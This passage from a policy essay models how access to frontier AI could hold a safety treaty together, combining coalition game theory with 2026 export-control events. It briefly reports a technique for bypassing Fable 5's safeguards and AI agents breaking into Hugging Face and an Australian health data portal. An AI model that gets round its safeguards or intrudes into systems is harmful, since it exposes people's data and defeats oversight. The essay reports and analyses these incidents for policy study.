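The country outside also has a reason to wait. While excluded, it loses 4.5 a year compared with returning, but if the members gave way it would gain 31.5 a year, so it would be willing to wait up to about 42 years. The outcome depends on which side expects the other to give way first, and the country outside has more to gain by waiting.

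Carraro and Siniscalco studied games played once, partly because repeated games allow too many outcomes. If players care enough about the future, many patterns of cooperation and punishment can be stable, including poor ones. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem. Narrowing down the outcomes requires further assumptions, for instance about discount rates or whether members would agree among themselves to call off a punishment.

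Members also have a reputational reason to carry out the threat. If they kept sharing research with one country that refused, others might also stop abating until only three cooperated. At r = 4, each country would then get at most 51.5 a year, compared with the 73.5 members get when nine exclude the tenth. The annual loss of 4 from carrying out the threat is small by comparison, as long as other countries would treat an exception as a precedent.

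A technological leader weakens both remedies. In the earlier example with nine followers, the leader gets 81.5 when the others exclude it and only 59 if it joins, so no length of exclusion would bring it back. Members could also share research with the leader without encouraging other countries to refuse to join, because a country with less to offer could not expect the same treatment.

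## Whether outsiders can be kept from frontier AI

An agreement on AI could use the same linkage as the climate package, with safety obligations in place of abatement and frontier AI access in place of shared research. Members would have to test their most capable models before release, guard them against theft and hold back any that proved too dangerous. Developers would spend time and money on these duties, while the lower risk of catastrophe would benefit every country, including those that impose no rules. A country could therefore free-ride on other countries' caution, just as it can on their abatement.

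For frontier AI, P_a and Q_a are the payoffs from the safety obligations, P_t and Q_t are the payoffs from access, and γ is the share of the value of access that outsiders miss. With leakage, the stable coalition in the ten-country example has 3 + 2γr members, rounded down. The value of r for frontier AI is unknown, so the example can show how the coalition's size changes with leakage but not how many states would sign. The example also assumes that all members contribute equally, although a few countries would supply nearly all the access.

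Frontier AI resembles research on productivity more than research on abatement. A government can use a capable model in its hospitals and tax offices whether or not it worries about AI risks, and Lessmann and Edenhofer found that research of this general kind attracts more members to a climate treaty. But a country that receives a powerful model may also be able to cause the harm the agreement is meant to prevent. The payoffs from safety and access therefore can't simply be added together, and the most valuable forms of access are often the riskiest to share.

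### Proposals that exchange access for safety

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies and loosely inspired by the rules for nuclear energy. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and stop non-members from undermining either commitment. Countries that would otherwise gain little from AI could choose among subsidized access to models, help adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity, and cash. In return, they would apply common safety standards aimed narrowly at catastrophic risks. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

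O'Keefe describes benefit-sharing as compensation for the costs of regulation, the role research plays in Carraro and Siniscalco's package. The threat of exclusion depends on control of computer chips. The United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90 per cent of advanced AI chips. China is trying to build an independent chip industry, and O'Keefe concedes that success would seriously weaken the agreement unless China were a member.

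An earlier proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), relies more on trade. It suggests an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, for compliance with minimum safety standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to export chips and models to them. The proposal borrows from aviation, where the US regulator can ban a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of international standards. The organization or a sister body would also share safe AI technology as a reward.

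An import ban gives countries a reason to join even when outsiders can get AI access. A country that can download a nearly equivalent model loses little by missing O'Keefe's benefits, but a ban would still keep it from selling its AI products in certified markets. If each certified market is worth *p* to an outsider's exporters, and we ignore what members lose by giving up the imports, the stable coalition in the example has 3 + 2(γr + *p*) members, up to the limit of ten. If *p* is 1, the ban adds two members even when outsiders get full access without joining.

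Trager and colleagues also suggest certifying only countries that have written the trade restrictions into domestic law. Uncertified countries would then lose access by default, and states would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. Tol and colleagues recommended a similar automatic exclusion for climate technology. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few key markets left, others might follow until the agreement weakened or collapsed.

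Neither proposal calculates how many states would join. Their underlying idea, trading knowledge for restraint, also appears in academic work on AI. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 article by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager listed in GovAI's *International institutions and agreements*, is about sharing knowledge to prevent dangerous technology races.

American policy since 2025 has made access conditional too, but mostly on security and political alignment. The AI Diffusion Rule, one of the Biden administration's last acts, covered advanced chips and the storage of model weights (the trained parameters). It sorted all countries into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

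Later proposals offered access to win partners. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States keep developing secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes the United States in computing power. In October 2025, the US Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program to promote packages of American hardware, software, models and applications. Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach To AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* (2025) describes the programme as part of a wider effort to build a US-led alliance and coordinate export controls.

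Joining an American-led group has not guaranteed access to the best models. In June 2026, the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals, while the White House was restricting their access to frontier AI. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes an Emirati official who asked that trusted partners help set common standards instead of having controls imposed on them. That would be close to exchanging access for safety. However, the same article reports that the American government rejects Europe's AI rules and that a European Commission spokesperson refuses to negotiate over them. A safety club would work only if the main supplier of access, in this case the United States, wanted the safety obligations.

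### What a club could offer

"Access" can mean several different goods, which differ in how easily they leak and in whether members can withdraw them from a country that stops complying.

| Good | What a member gains | What leaks | Whether members can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model use | Strong models without having to own the hardware | Answers that rivals can use to train their own models | Yes, within hours |
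| Restricted high-capability versions | Abilities that public versions block, such as advanced cyber work | Unauthorized use, and security fixes that protect everyone | Yes, within hours |
| Model weights | Independent use and the freedom to adapt the model | The whole model, if someone copies the files | No, once a country has a copy |
| Computing power | The capacity to train and run models | Resold chips and remote use from other countries | Remote use and future deliveries, but not chips already delivered |
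| Research knowledge | The ability to build better models | Publications, staff who change jobs, and personal contacts | Only knowledge not yet shared |

Hosted use means the model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers, and the customer sends requests over the internet. The customer doesn't receive the weights but can train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's output. OpenAI has also accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling its models.

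Weights give a country more independence, so they are a more valuable reward but are less effective at holding a coalition together. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed agreement could let a country defect and keep the computing equipment and weights it had received. In the ten-country example, all ten countries stay in when r = 5 and γ = 0.7. If a country that left could keep half of what it would otherwise lose, the largest coalition that no member wants to leave would have only six countries. The full reward might still persuade others to sign, but they could then leave with the weights.

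Research knowledge has the same problem, and the agreement itself can spread that knowledge. Trager and colleagues warn that less advanced states might use an international body to learn technological secrets, as some historians believe happened at the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also note that the understanding needed to create frontier systems is spreading.

Computing power is easier to control because chips are physical and few companies make them. But a company that cannot buy chips can rent them in a third country. To close this gap, the US Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 requiring exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)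 puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so smaller rentals remain possible.

The rule also restricts chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that data centres already providing large amounts of computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days to obtain licences. Members of an AI club could use similar rules to withdraw computing power from a country that had already signed contracts and come to depend on that power. They still could not recover chips the country owned, unless controls built into the hardware could disable them. O'Keefe considers such controls speculative.

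Hosted use is therefore the easiest good to withdraw, while weights and knowledge are the hardest. A club could give new members hosted use first and release more permanent benefits only after years of compliance, though each release would reduce the club's leverage over the recipient.

### Restricted releases and the order of June 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, already limit who can use some of their most capable models. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its most powerful model, from its Mythos line, too dangerous for public release. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) reports that only the US government and a few dozen trusted cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies could test it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to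 a more limited group.

Days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and switched both models off for all customers. It said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). This was the first known time the US had used export controls on a particular frontier model, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out.

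The government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that the flaw justified the order. It describes the technique as narrow and says other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities.

On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and institutions regained access, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), and their foreign employees could use it too. Fable became publicly available again on 1 July, with additional safeguards. Ya Libnan's article says that the government had lifted the controls on both models by then but could reimpose them. It adds that Anthropic had planned to offer Mythos to 150 more organizations in over 15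 countries, and that the European Commission was still negotiating for access.

The order shows that a government can withdraw hosted access within hours, but the first attempt also cut off American users. A list of approved organizations was more precise, but it doesn't divide users neatly by country, because an approved company can have foreign employees and an excluded country's companies can have subsidiaries elsewhere. A coalition of states would have to decide which of these users count as outsiders.

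Restricted release did not guarantee secrecy either. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) mentions reports that American officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. If the reports are correct, some access leaked within days of the release.

The power to withdraw access can also make that access less valuable. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that if the United States could cut off access overnight, it would harm both the economies that depend on American AI and the companies that sell it. Countries that expect arbitrary interruptions have reason to build or buy alternatives. This lowers r, so a more reliable means of exclusion could produce a smaller coalition. Members could limit this effect by committing to withdraw access only from countries that break the safety rules.

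OpenAI has been more selective with GPT-6 Astra. In September, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned a broad release but would let only a limited group of testers use the model's full power. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorized research on software vulnerabilities. Its first users are vetted customers, whose requests must by default come from approved networks (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*). OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidize access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, which resembles the benefit-sharing O'Keefe proposes for states.

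Much of the benefit from GPT-6 Cyber goes to people who cannot use it. OpenAI says its researchers used the model to help develop working exploits for 588 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The company reported 304 critical findings to the software's maintainers, along with proposed fixes. Independent verification of its results is limited so far. When maintainers adopt a fix, everyone who updates the software is safer, including people in countries without access to the model. Outsiders can therefore still receive the model's defensive benefits when a developer restricts access to it, just as countries outside the climate coalition would still get cleaner air if the coalition kept its abatement technology secret.

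Using the model to attack is different, because the attacker keeps the advantage. That makes the restricted version more excludable, but a safety agreement should hardly offer the ability to attack as a way to attract members.

### The withdrawal that OpenAI reversed

OpenAI's dispute with the coding tool Cursor tested one company's threat to cut off another's access to its models. After Musk's company SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it would stop supplying Cursor with its current models and would not provide future ones. It proposed 12 November as the cutoff date. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, given past breaches by Musk's companies.

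Cursor had other suppliers. Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic, and that within hours of the announcement Anthropic promised more computing capacity for its models on Cursor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that users could also have kept some access to OpenAI's models by connecting their own OpenAI accounts for some features or installing OpenAI's coding extension.

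OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended access at the deadline and announced a new agreement on 2 December. The agreement also makes the GPT-6 models, including Astra, available in the tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections for the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs.

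OpenAI's change of mind could mean that the threat worked, because SpaceX accepted stricter terms, or that OpenAI was unwilling to lose the business. The companies have not disclosed the details of the protections, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI has not explained its decision. Clubic also relays speculation by TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its planned stock market listing. The case therefore leaves unclear whether such threats are credible, but it shows how a rival supplier weakens them.

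In terms of the ten-country example, a country that leaves loses only the difference between the club's access and the best alternative. It may lose very little if only one developer refuses to serve it. An AI club would need all suppliers of comparable models to refuse together, as members of some export control groups do when they promise not to undercut one another's refusals. O'Keefe's third commitment, to stop non-members from undermining the agreement, has the same purpose.

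### How far behind outsiders would be

Outsiders always have one alternative: open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their lag behind the best closed models gives a rough estimate of γ:

γ ≈ lag in months ÷ months for which a capability stays valuable

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at four months. If a capability keeps its full value for 24 months, γ is 4/24, or about 0.17. With r = 5, the stable coalition has four members, only one more than if it had no access to offer.

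The 24-month figure is an assumption, and so is constant value until the end of that period. If value instead falls steadily to zero over the 24 months, the early months count for more, and the share that outsiders miss is 1 − (1 − lag/24)². The table gives both versions, with r = 5 throughout.

| Lag | γ if value stays constant | Members | γ if value falls steadily | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
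| 4 months | 0.17 | 4 | 0.31 | 6 |
| 6 months | 0.25 | 5 | 0.44 | 7 |
| 8 months | 0.33 | 6 | 0.56 | 8 |
| 12 months | 0.50 | 8 | 0.75 | 10 |

If value stays constant, all ten countries join only when the lag reaches about 17 months, or when access is worth much more. With a four-month lag, r would have to be 21.

Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in May 2026 that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American one released about six months earlier. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports both findings. But it also reports that in July the Chinese model Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, and that the model's developer promised to publish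 the weights within two weeks. One leaderboard is weaker evidence than a broad evaluation, but a coalition can't count on a lag of even four months for every use.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber capabilities. Under the constant-value assumption, that gives a γ between 0.17 and 0.29 and a coalition of four or five members. The lag may be different in medicine or engineering.

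A few months' lead can matter a great deal in cybersecurity. The institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated attack on a company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the two Astra models succeeded in every uninterrupted run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 in late June and was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra by the start of September, little more than two months later. A defender with the newer model could find and fix weaknesses before an attacker had anything comparable, so the constant-value estimate may understate the value of the first months of access.

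A setup error limits what the test shows, because it gave the models more internal access than the researchers had intended. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also states that the cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe what ordinary customers can do. For a country choosing between membership and open-weight models, the relevant comparison is between the open-weight models and the version that members would receive.

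#### What the lag leaves out

Weights are of limited use without enough chips to run them. Trager and colleagues note that using a model takes much less computing power than building one, so many states could run an open-weight model on a modest scale. Running it for a whole economy is harder. Suppose outsiders who have the weights can get only half of a model's value because they lack computing power. With a four-month lag and constant value, γ rises from 0.17 to 0.58, and the coalition grows from four members to eight. In this calculation, controlling chips enlarges the coalition as much as tripling the lag to twelve months.

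Outsiders might also fall further behind over time if members use their early access to each new model to speed up their research and build the next one sooner. But this advantage would go mainly to countries with their own AI developers and large amounts of computing power. A member that could only send requests to a hosted model would gain less, especially if its contract forbade training a competing model on the answers.

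Copying has the opposite effect. If it cut the lag from four months to two, γ would fall to 0.08 and the coalition would have three members, the same number as if it had no access to offer. Current estimates of the lag already reflect any distillation that helped open-weight developers catch up, so better protection of hosted models might lengthen the lag. Theft of a new model's weights would do far more damage, because whoever obtained them would have no lag for that model.

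The lag also depends on whether developers keep publishing their models' weights. Anyone can now download the leading Chinese models, and an American withdrawal of access cannot remove those copies. If the Chinese developers switched to offering only hosted access, outsiders would have to rely on older downloads or on a supplier that could cut them off.

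## Unequal states, rivalry and the safety obligation in an AI club

Two rival countries produce nearly all frontier AI, but the calculation of coalition sizes from the lag of open-weight models was based on ten equal suppliers. A safety obligation also differs from an obligation to cut emissions, because emissions cuts add up, so even a small climate coalition does some good, while one careless AI developer could cause a disaster however careful the others are.

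### One main supplier and one rival

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. In a chart by Poleg based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

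In an AI club, the leader would shut out followers, and it would lose much less than the followers did in the Kyoto simulations, where they had to shut out the technological leader and so lost its research. When ten identical countries share research at r = 3.5, the other nine lose a combined 31.5 if they exclude one. If a single leader supplies all the access, it loses only what the excluded follower paid, and the other followers lose nothing.

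But access cannot hold the leader itself to the safety obligations. Suppose safety effort has the same costs and benefits as abatement, and the leader supplies access worth 31.5 to each of nine followers that accept the obligations. If the leader accepts them too, it gets 50 and each follower gets 81.5. If it exempts itself but keeps supplying the followers, it gets 81.5 and each follower gets 73. The nine still comply, because a country that leaves a coalition of nine gains 24 but loses access worth 31.5.

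The followers could refuse to comply unless the leader also complied. If cooperation then shrank to three countries and the leader withdrew access, the leader would get only 15.5, so it has reason to avoid that outcome. But no follower would get more than 15.5 either, and each gets 73 by accepting the leader's exemption, so the leader can expect them to give in.

Exempting the leader would leave out some of the developers that most need the obligations. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later blamed an OpenAI agent for a breach of a government health data portal. Both incidents involved an American company's models, so withholding American models from other countries would not have prevented them.

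The United States needs things that other countries have, including Taiwan's chip manufacturing and China's critical minerals. A package that included them could give the leader something to lose. The United States also has its own reasons for caution, since an American accident would harm Americans first, but those reasons exist with or without a club.

#### What China would gain

China resembles the technological leader in the earlier example with nine followers, which gained so little from its partners that no length of exclusion would bring it back. Some Chinese developers have models only months behind the American frontier, so a subscription to an American model would add little. Beijing would also have to trust Washington not to cancel it.

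Computing power would be a stronger inducement. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Buyers in China value foreign AI chips enough to risk buying smuggled ones. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power.

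Demand for the chips that China can buy legally seems much weaker. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chip industry (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Bessent was defending the administration's chip policy, so his account may be selective. If he is right, China is already spending money to become less dependent, and an offer of chips would have to be generous and reliable to change its course. The United States is also least willing to let China have the chips it would want most.

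### An advantage that shrinks as members join

A government may want frontier AI partly because other governments lack it. In the earlier crowding example, members earned less as more countries shared the research. Military and commercial superiority is an extreme case of this effect, because it disappears once everyone has the same technology.

Rivalry does not weaken a follower's reason to join. Suppose, in the ten-country example, that access is valuable only as an edge over countries without it. Each country with access gains *a* from each country without it, which loses the same amount. A member that leaves gives up its edge over the outsiders and falls behind the remaining members, so it loses 9*a* whatever the coalition's size. At *a* = 3.5 this loss is 31.5, just enough to keep all ten countries in.

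It does weaken the leader's reason to admit anyone. The table shows the payoff for a leader that starts with sole access and takes on the same safety obligations as the countries it admits.

| Countries with access | Leader's payoff at *a* = 3.5 | Leader's payoff at *a* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the leader alone) | 41 | 54.5 |
| 3 | 36 | 46.5 |
| 5 | 35 | 42.5 |
| 7 | 38 | 42.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |

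At *a* = 3.5, the leader prefers the full coalition to keeping the technology to itself, but it loses from the first few admissions and is better off only when nine countries have access, so it would have to be confident that the coalition would grow that far. At *a* = 5, it prefers not to share the technology at all.

Much of AI's value doesn't depend on what other countries have. A model that helps doctors in one country is no less useful to them when doctors elsewhere have it too. Europe's experience in June 2026, when the United States cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, suggests that this value and a country's advantage over others both matter. The French research minister, Philippe Baptiste, warned that the interruption threatened progress in mathematics and the advanced sciences, which would be a loss whatever other countries had. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI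 models in Europe* (2026) adds that the interruption put European researchers at a disadvantage to American ones.

American officials emphasize their country's lead. Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, and VOA reports that President Trump does not want to share it with China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA quotes, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, neither side has yet accepted its position, which makes a deal harder.

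#### When sharing reduces the incentive to race

Sharing can also make rivals safer by reducing what they stand to win. Suppose two countries race for an advantage worth 100. If both test their models carefully, each has an even chance of winning. A country that rushes while the other is careful raises its chance to 80 per cent, but adds a 10 per cent risk of a disaster in which each country would lose 200.

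If both countries are careful, each expects 50. A country that rushes alone expects 80 from the race minus 20 for the risk, or 60. If both rush, each expects 12, but a country that is careful while its rival rushes expects nothing. Each therefore rushes, whatever the other does.

Now suppose the two countries agree that the winner will pass on a quarter of the advantage, so that winning is worth 75 and losing 25. A country then gets 50 by being careful and 45 by rushing if its rival is careful, and 15 by being careful and 12 by rushing if its rival rushes. Neither country gains by cutting corners, so no one has to inspect anyone's testing or exclude anyone.

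The agreement depends on the winner keeping its promise to share, which would be hard to enforce against a country that had just gained a decisive advantage. A country confident of winning might also refuse to sign. At even odds, sharing doesn't change either country's expected prize. But if one country had an 80 per cent chance of winning even when both were careful, the agreement would lower its expected prize from 80 to 65.

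### When access adds to the danger

The payoffs from safety and access can't simply be added if access creates danger. A member might follow every rule and still lose a model's weights to thieves, or fail to notice a customer using the model for an attack.

Suppose an outsider without access has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a compliant member with access has a 3 per cent chance. With five members and five outsiders, the chance of avoiding a disaster is about 82 per cent. If all ten countries are members, it falls to about 74 per cent. Each country that joins therefore raises the risk of disaster, even though it follows the rules.

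Different assumptions could just as easily reverse the result. If excluded countries built their own models without safeguards and each had a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, going from five members to ten would raise the chance of avoiding one from 66 to 74 per cent. The result depends on whether a compliant country with access is more or less dangerous than the same country if excluded. Access to hosted models with restricted functions probably adds little risk, because the supplier can monitor their use. Sharing weights adds much more, because nobody can take them back from a careless holder.

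Countries with weak security often have the most to gain from access, so giving them access without helping them protect it could defeat the agreement's purpose. A club would add less risk by offering subsidized hosted use, help with defence and support for local testing than by offering model weights or large amounts of computing power.

### Safety that one outsider can undo

In the climate example, a unit of abatement is worth the same whoever provides it and however many countries have already joined. This may not be true of safety. Suppose members never cause a disaster and each outsider independently has a 10 per cent chance of causing one.

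| Outsiders | Chance of avoiding a disaster | Improvement if one more country joins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 4 points |
| 7 | 48% | 5 points |
| 5 | 59% | 7 points |
| 3 | 73% | 8 points |
| 1 | 90% | 10 points |

The last country to join adds more than twice as much safety as the first, so the incentive to free-ride weakens as more countries comply. Suppose a disaster costs each country 100 and following the rules costs 30. The first country to comply reduces its own expected loss by about 4, so access must be worth at least 26 to it. The tenth reduces its expected loss by 10, so it needs access worth only 20. Under abatement, by contrast, the research needed to hold the coalition together rises from nothing at three members to 31.5 at ten.

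Access worth 26.1 or more would therefore bring in every country, because each one that joins makes it easier to attract the next. If access were worth less than 20, no country would join. Between those values, either every country complies or none does, depending on what each expects the others to do. Getting started is then the hard part, and a few early commitments from important countries could lead the rest to follow.

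A coalition of nine would also have good reason to pay the tenth country to join. If joining brought no access, it would leave the tenth country 20 worse off, while the other nine would gain 10 each, or 90 in total. Exclusion is less useful at this stage, because the excluded country would still have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. But if countries expect a payment for joining last, each has a reason to wait.

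All this depends on how much risk each outsider poses. If each had only a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the first country to join would add 0.9 percentage points of safety and the last would add 1, so safety would be almost as additive as abatement. At 50 per cent, the first would add a tenth of a point and the last would add 50. Estimates of the risk from a single unregulated frontier developer vary so widely that either case could apply.

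#### Which countries have to be inside

The countries are unlikely to be equally dangerous. Suppose the leader and its rival would each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if they stayed outside the agreement, and the other eight would each have a 0.5 per cent chance.

| Who follows the rules | Chance of avoiding a disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 78% |
| The eight smaller countries | 81% |
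| The leader and the eight smaller countries | 90% |
| The leader and its rival only | 96% |
| All ten | 100% |

A club of nine that left out the rival would be less safe than an agreement between the two large powers alone. The number of members, which most of the coalition literature tries to explain, would therefore be a poor measure of success. An American-led club could attract many countries with its models and chips and still leave out the country whose participation mattered most, because that country would gain so little from access.

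Smaller countries may become more important if frontier capabilities spread. They can already run open-weight models, and an attacker doesn't need to train a new one. Membership would have to be broad to address dangers from using models, but it could be narrow for dangers that arise only in building the most advanced systems, while computing power remains concentrated.

### Whether the leader would carry out the threat

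Among identical countries, the threat of exclusion was not credible in a single round. An AI leader has stronger reasons to exclude others, since it may want to keep its lead and may fear what a careless country would do with the technology. These motives affect the offer differently.

Suppose a country pays the leader 5 for access. The leader compares this payment with the advantage it loses by sharing and the danger of giving access to a country that does not follow the rules.

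| Advantage lost by sharing | Danger if the country breaks the rules | Leader's gain from serving a compliant country | Leader's gain from serving a non-compliant country | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Serves both |
| 8 | 0 | −3 | −3 | Serves neither |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | −8 | Serves only the compliant country |

In the first case, the threat to withhold access is not credible, and in the second, the promise to grant it is not credible. Only the third case makes access depend on how the country behaves without relying on reputation or a binding treaty. The risk that makes access awkward to share can therefore also make the conditional offer credible, provided that compliance reduces that risk.

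An ally may give the leader benefits beyond the fee. If excluding the country would end military cooperation worth 10, the leader in the third case would gain 2 by serving it even when it broke the rules. The threat of exclusion is then weakest against close allies, which are the countries most likely to be offered access.

#### What the decisions of 2026 suggest

The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that the United States was willing to cut off its allies along with everyone else, and to accept a considerable commercial cost. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and it argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. Shortly before lifting the controls, the government also told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6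 to trusted partners, according to *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*.

But the three conditions IO+ lists for lifting the order all applied to Anthropic, not to the countries that lost access. The company had to look for and address security risks in its models, coordinate safety standards and release procedures with the government, and report malicious activity immediately. A European government could not have restored its citizens' access by adopting better safety rules.

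The reversal also did not restore everyone's access equally. IO+ describes both models as available again in Europe, but News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Anthropic was restoring Mythos 5 only to a vetted group of American organizations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Such a concern could support a conditional offer, but the government used it to judge a company's safeguards rather than a country's.

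Exclusion reduces sales and also encourages allies to build alternatives. IO+ reports that the interruption undermined European trust in the United States as a technology partner. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded by raising technological sovereignty and pointing to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips.

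The November rule on remote computing came closer to a condition on states. Besides requiring licences, the Commerce Department warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or trade blacklisting, according to The Vanguard USA. This would penalize a government for what it allows within its borders, much as a club would. But the rule targets helping restricted companies get chips, so a country could enforce it perfectly while letting its own developers release dangerous models.

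The administration was divided over that rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds evidence of the split in the Commerce Department's announcement, which says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The law firm adds that the department had earlier advised that its export regulations did not cover computing services, and had supported a bill to extend its powers to them. A threat is less convincing if departments disagree about it and its legal basis could be challenged.

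China could also retaliate, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the rule appeared. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, and that new controls on rare earths would wreck the two countries' trade truce. The United States issued the rule anyway, days before a summit. It seems that the American government will accept significant harm to keep technology from a rival. That is different from withholding it from a friendly country that has neglected its safety duties, which no decision in 2025 or 2026 tested.

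### Whether anyone could see a breach

A threat to exclude countries that break the rules works only if the other members can tell when they do. A member that cheats in secret gains more than one that leaves openly, because the others don't know to reduce their own effort in response. In the full coalition of ten, a country gains 31.5 by leaving openly and 40.5 by secretly reducing its effort from ten units to one.

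Suppose inspectors detect a cheating member 60 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse an honest one 5 per cent of the time, and either finding leads to exclusion. Cheating then raises the chance of losing access by 55 percentage points. To deter cheating, access must be worth about 74, compared with 40.5 if inspection were perfect. With ten honest members, inspectors would also have a 40 per cent chance each year of wrongly accusing at least one. Automatic exclusion would therefore soon punish innocent countries, but allowing appeals would make enforcement slower and more open to political pressure.

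Computing power is probably the easiest thing to observe, but current estimates are far from precise. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such discrepancies can reveal large-scale diversion, but not which data centre received the chips.

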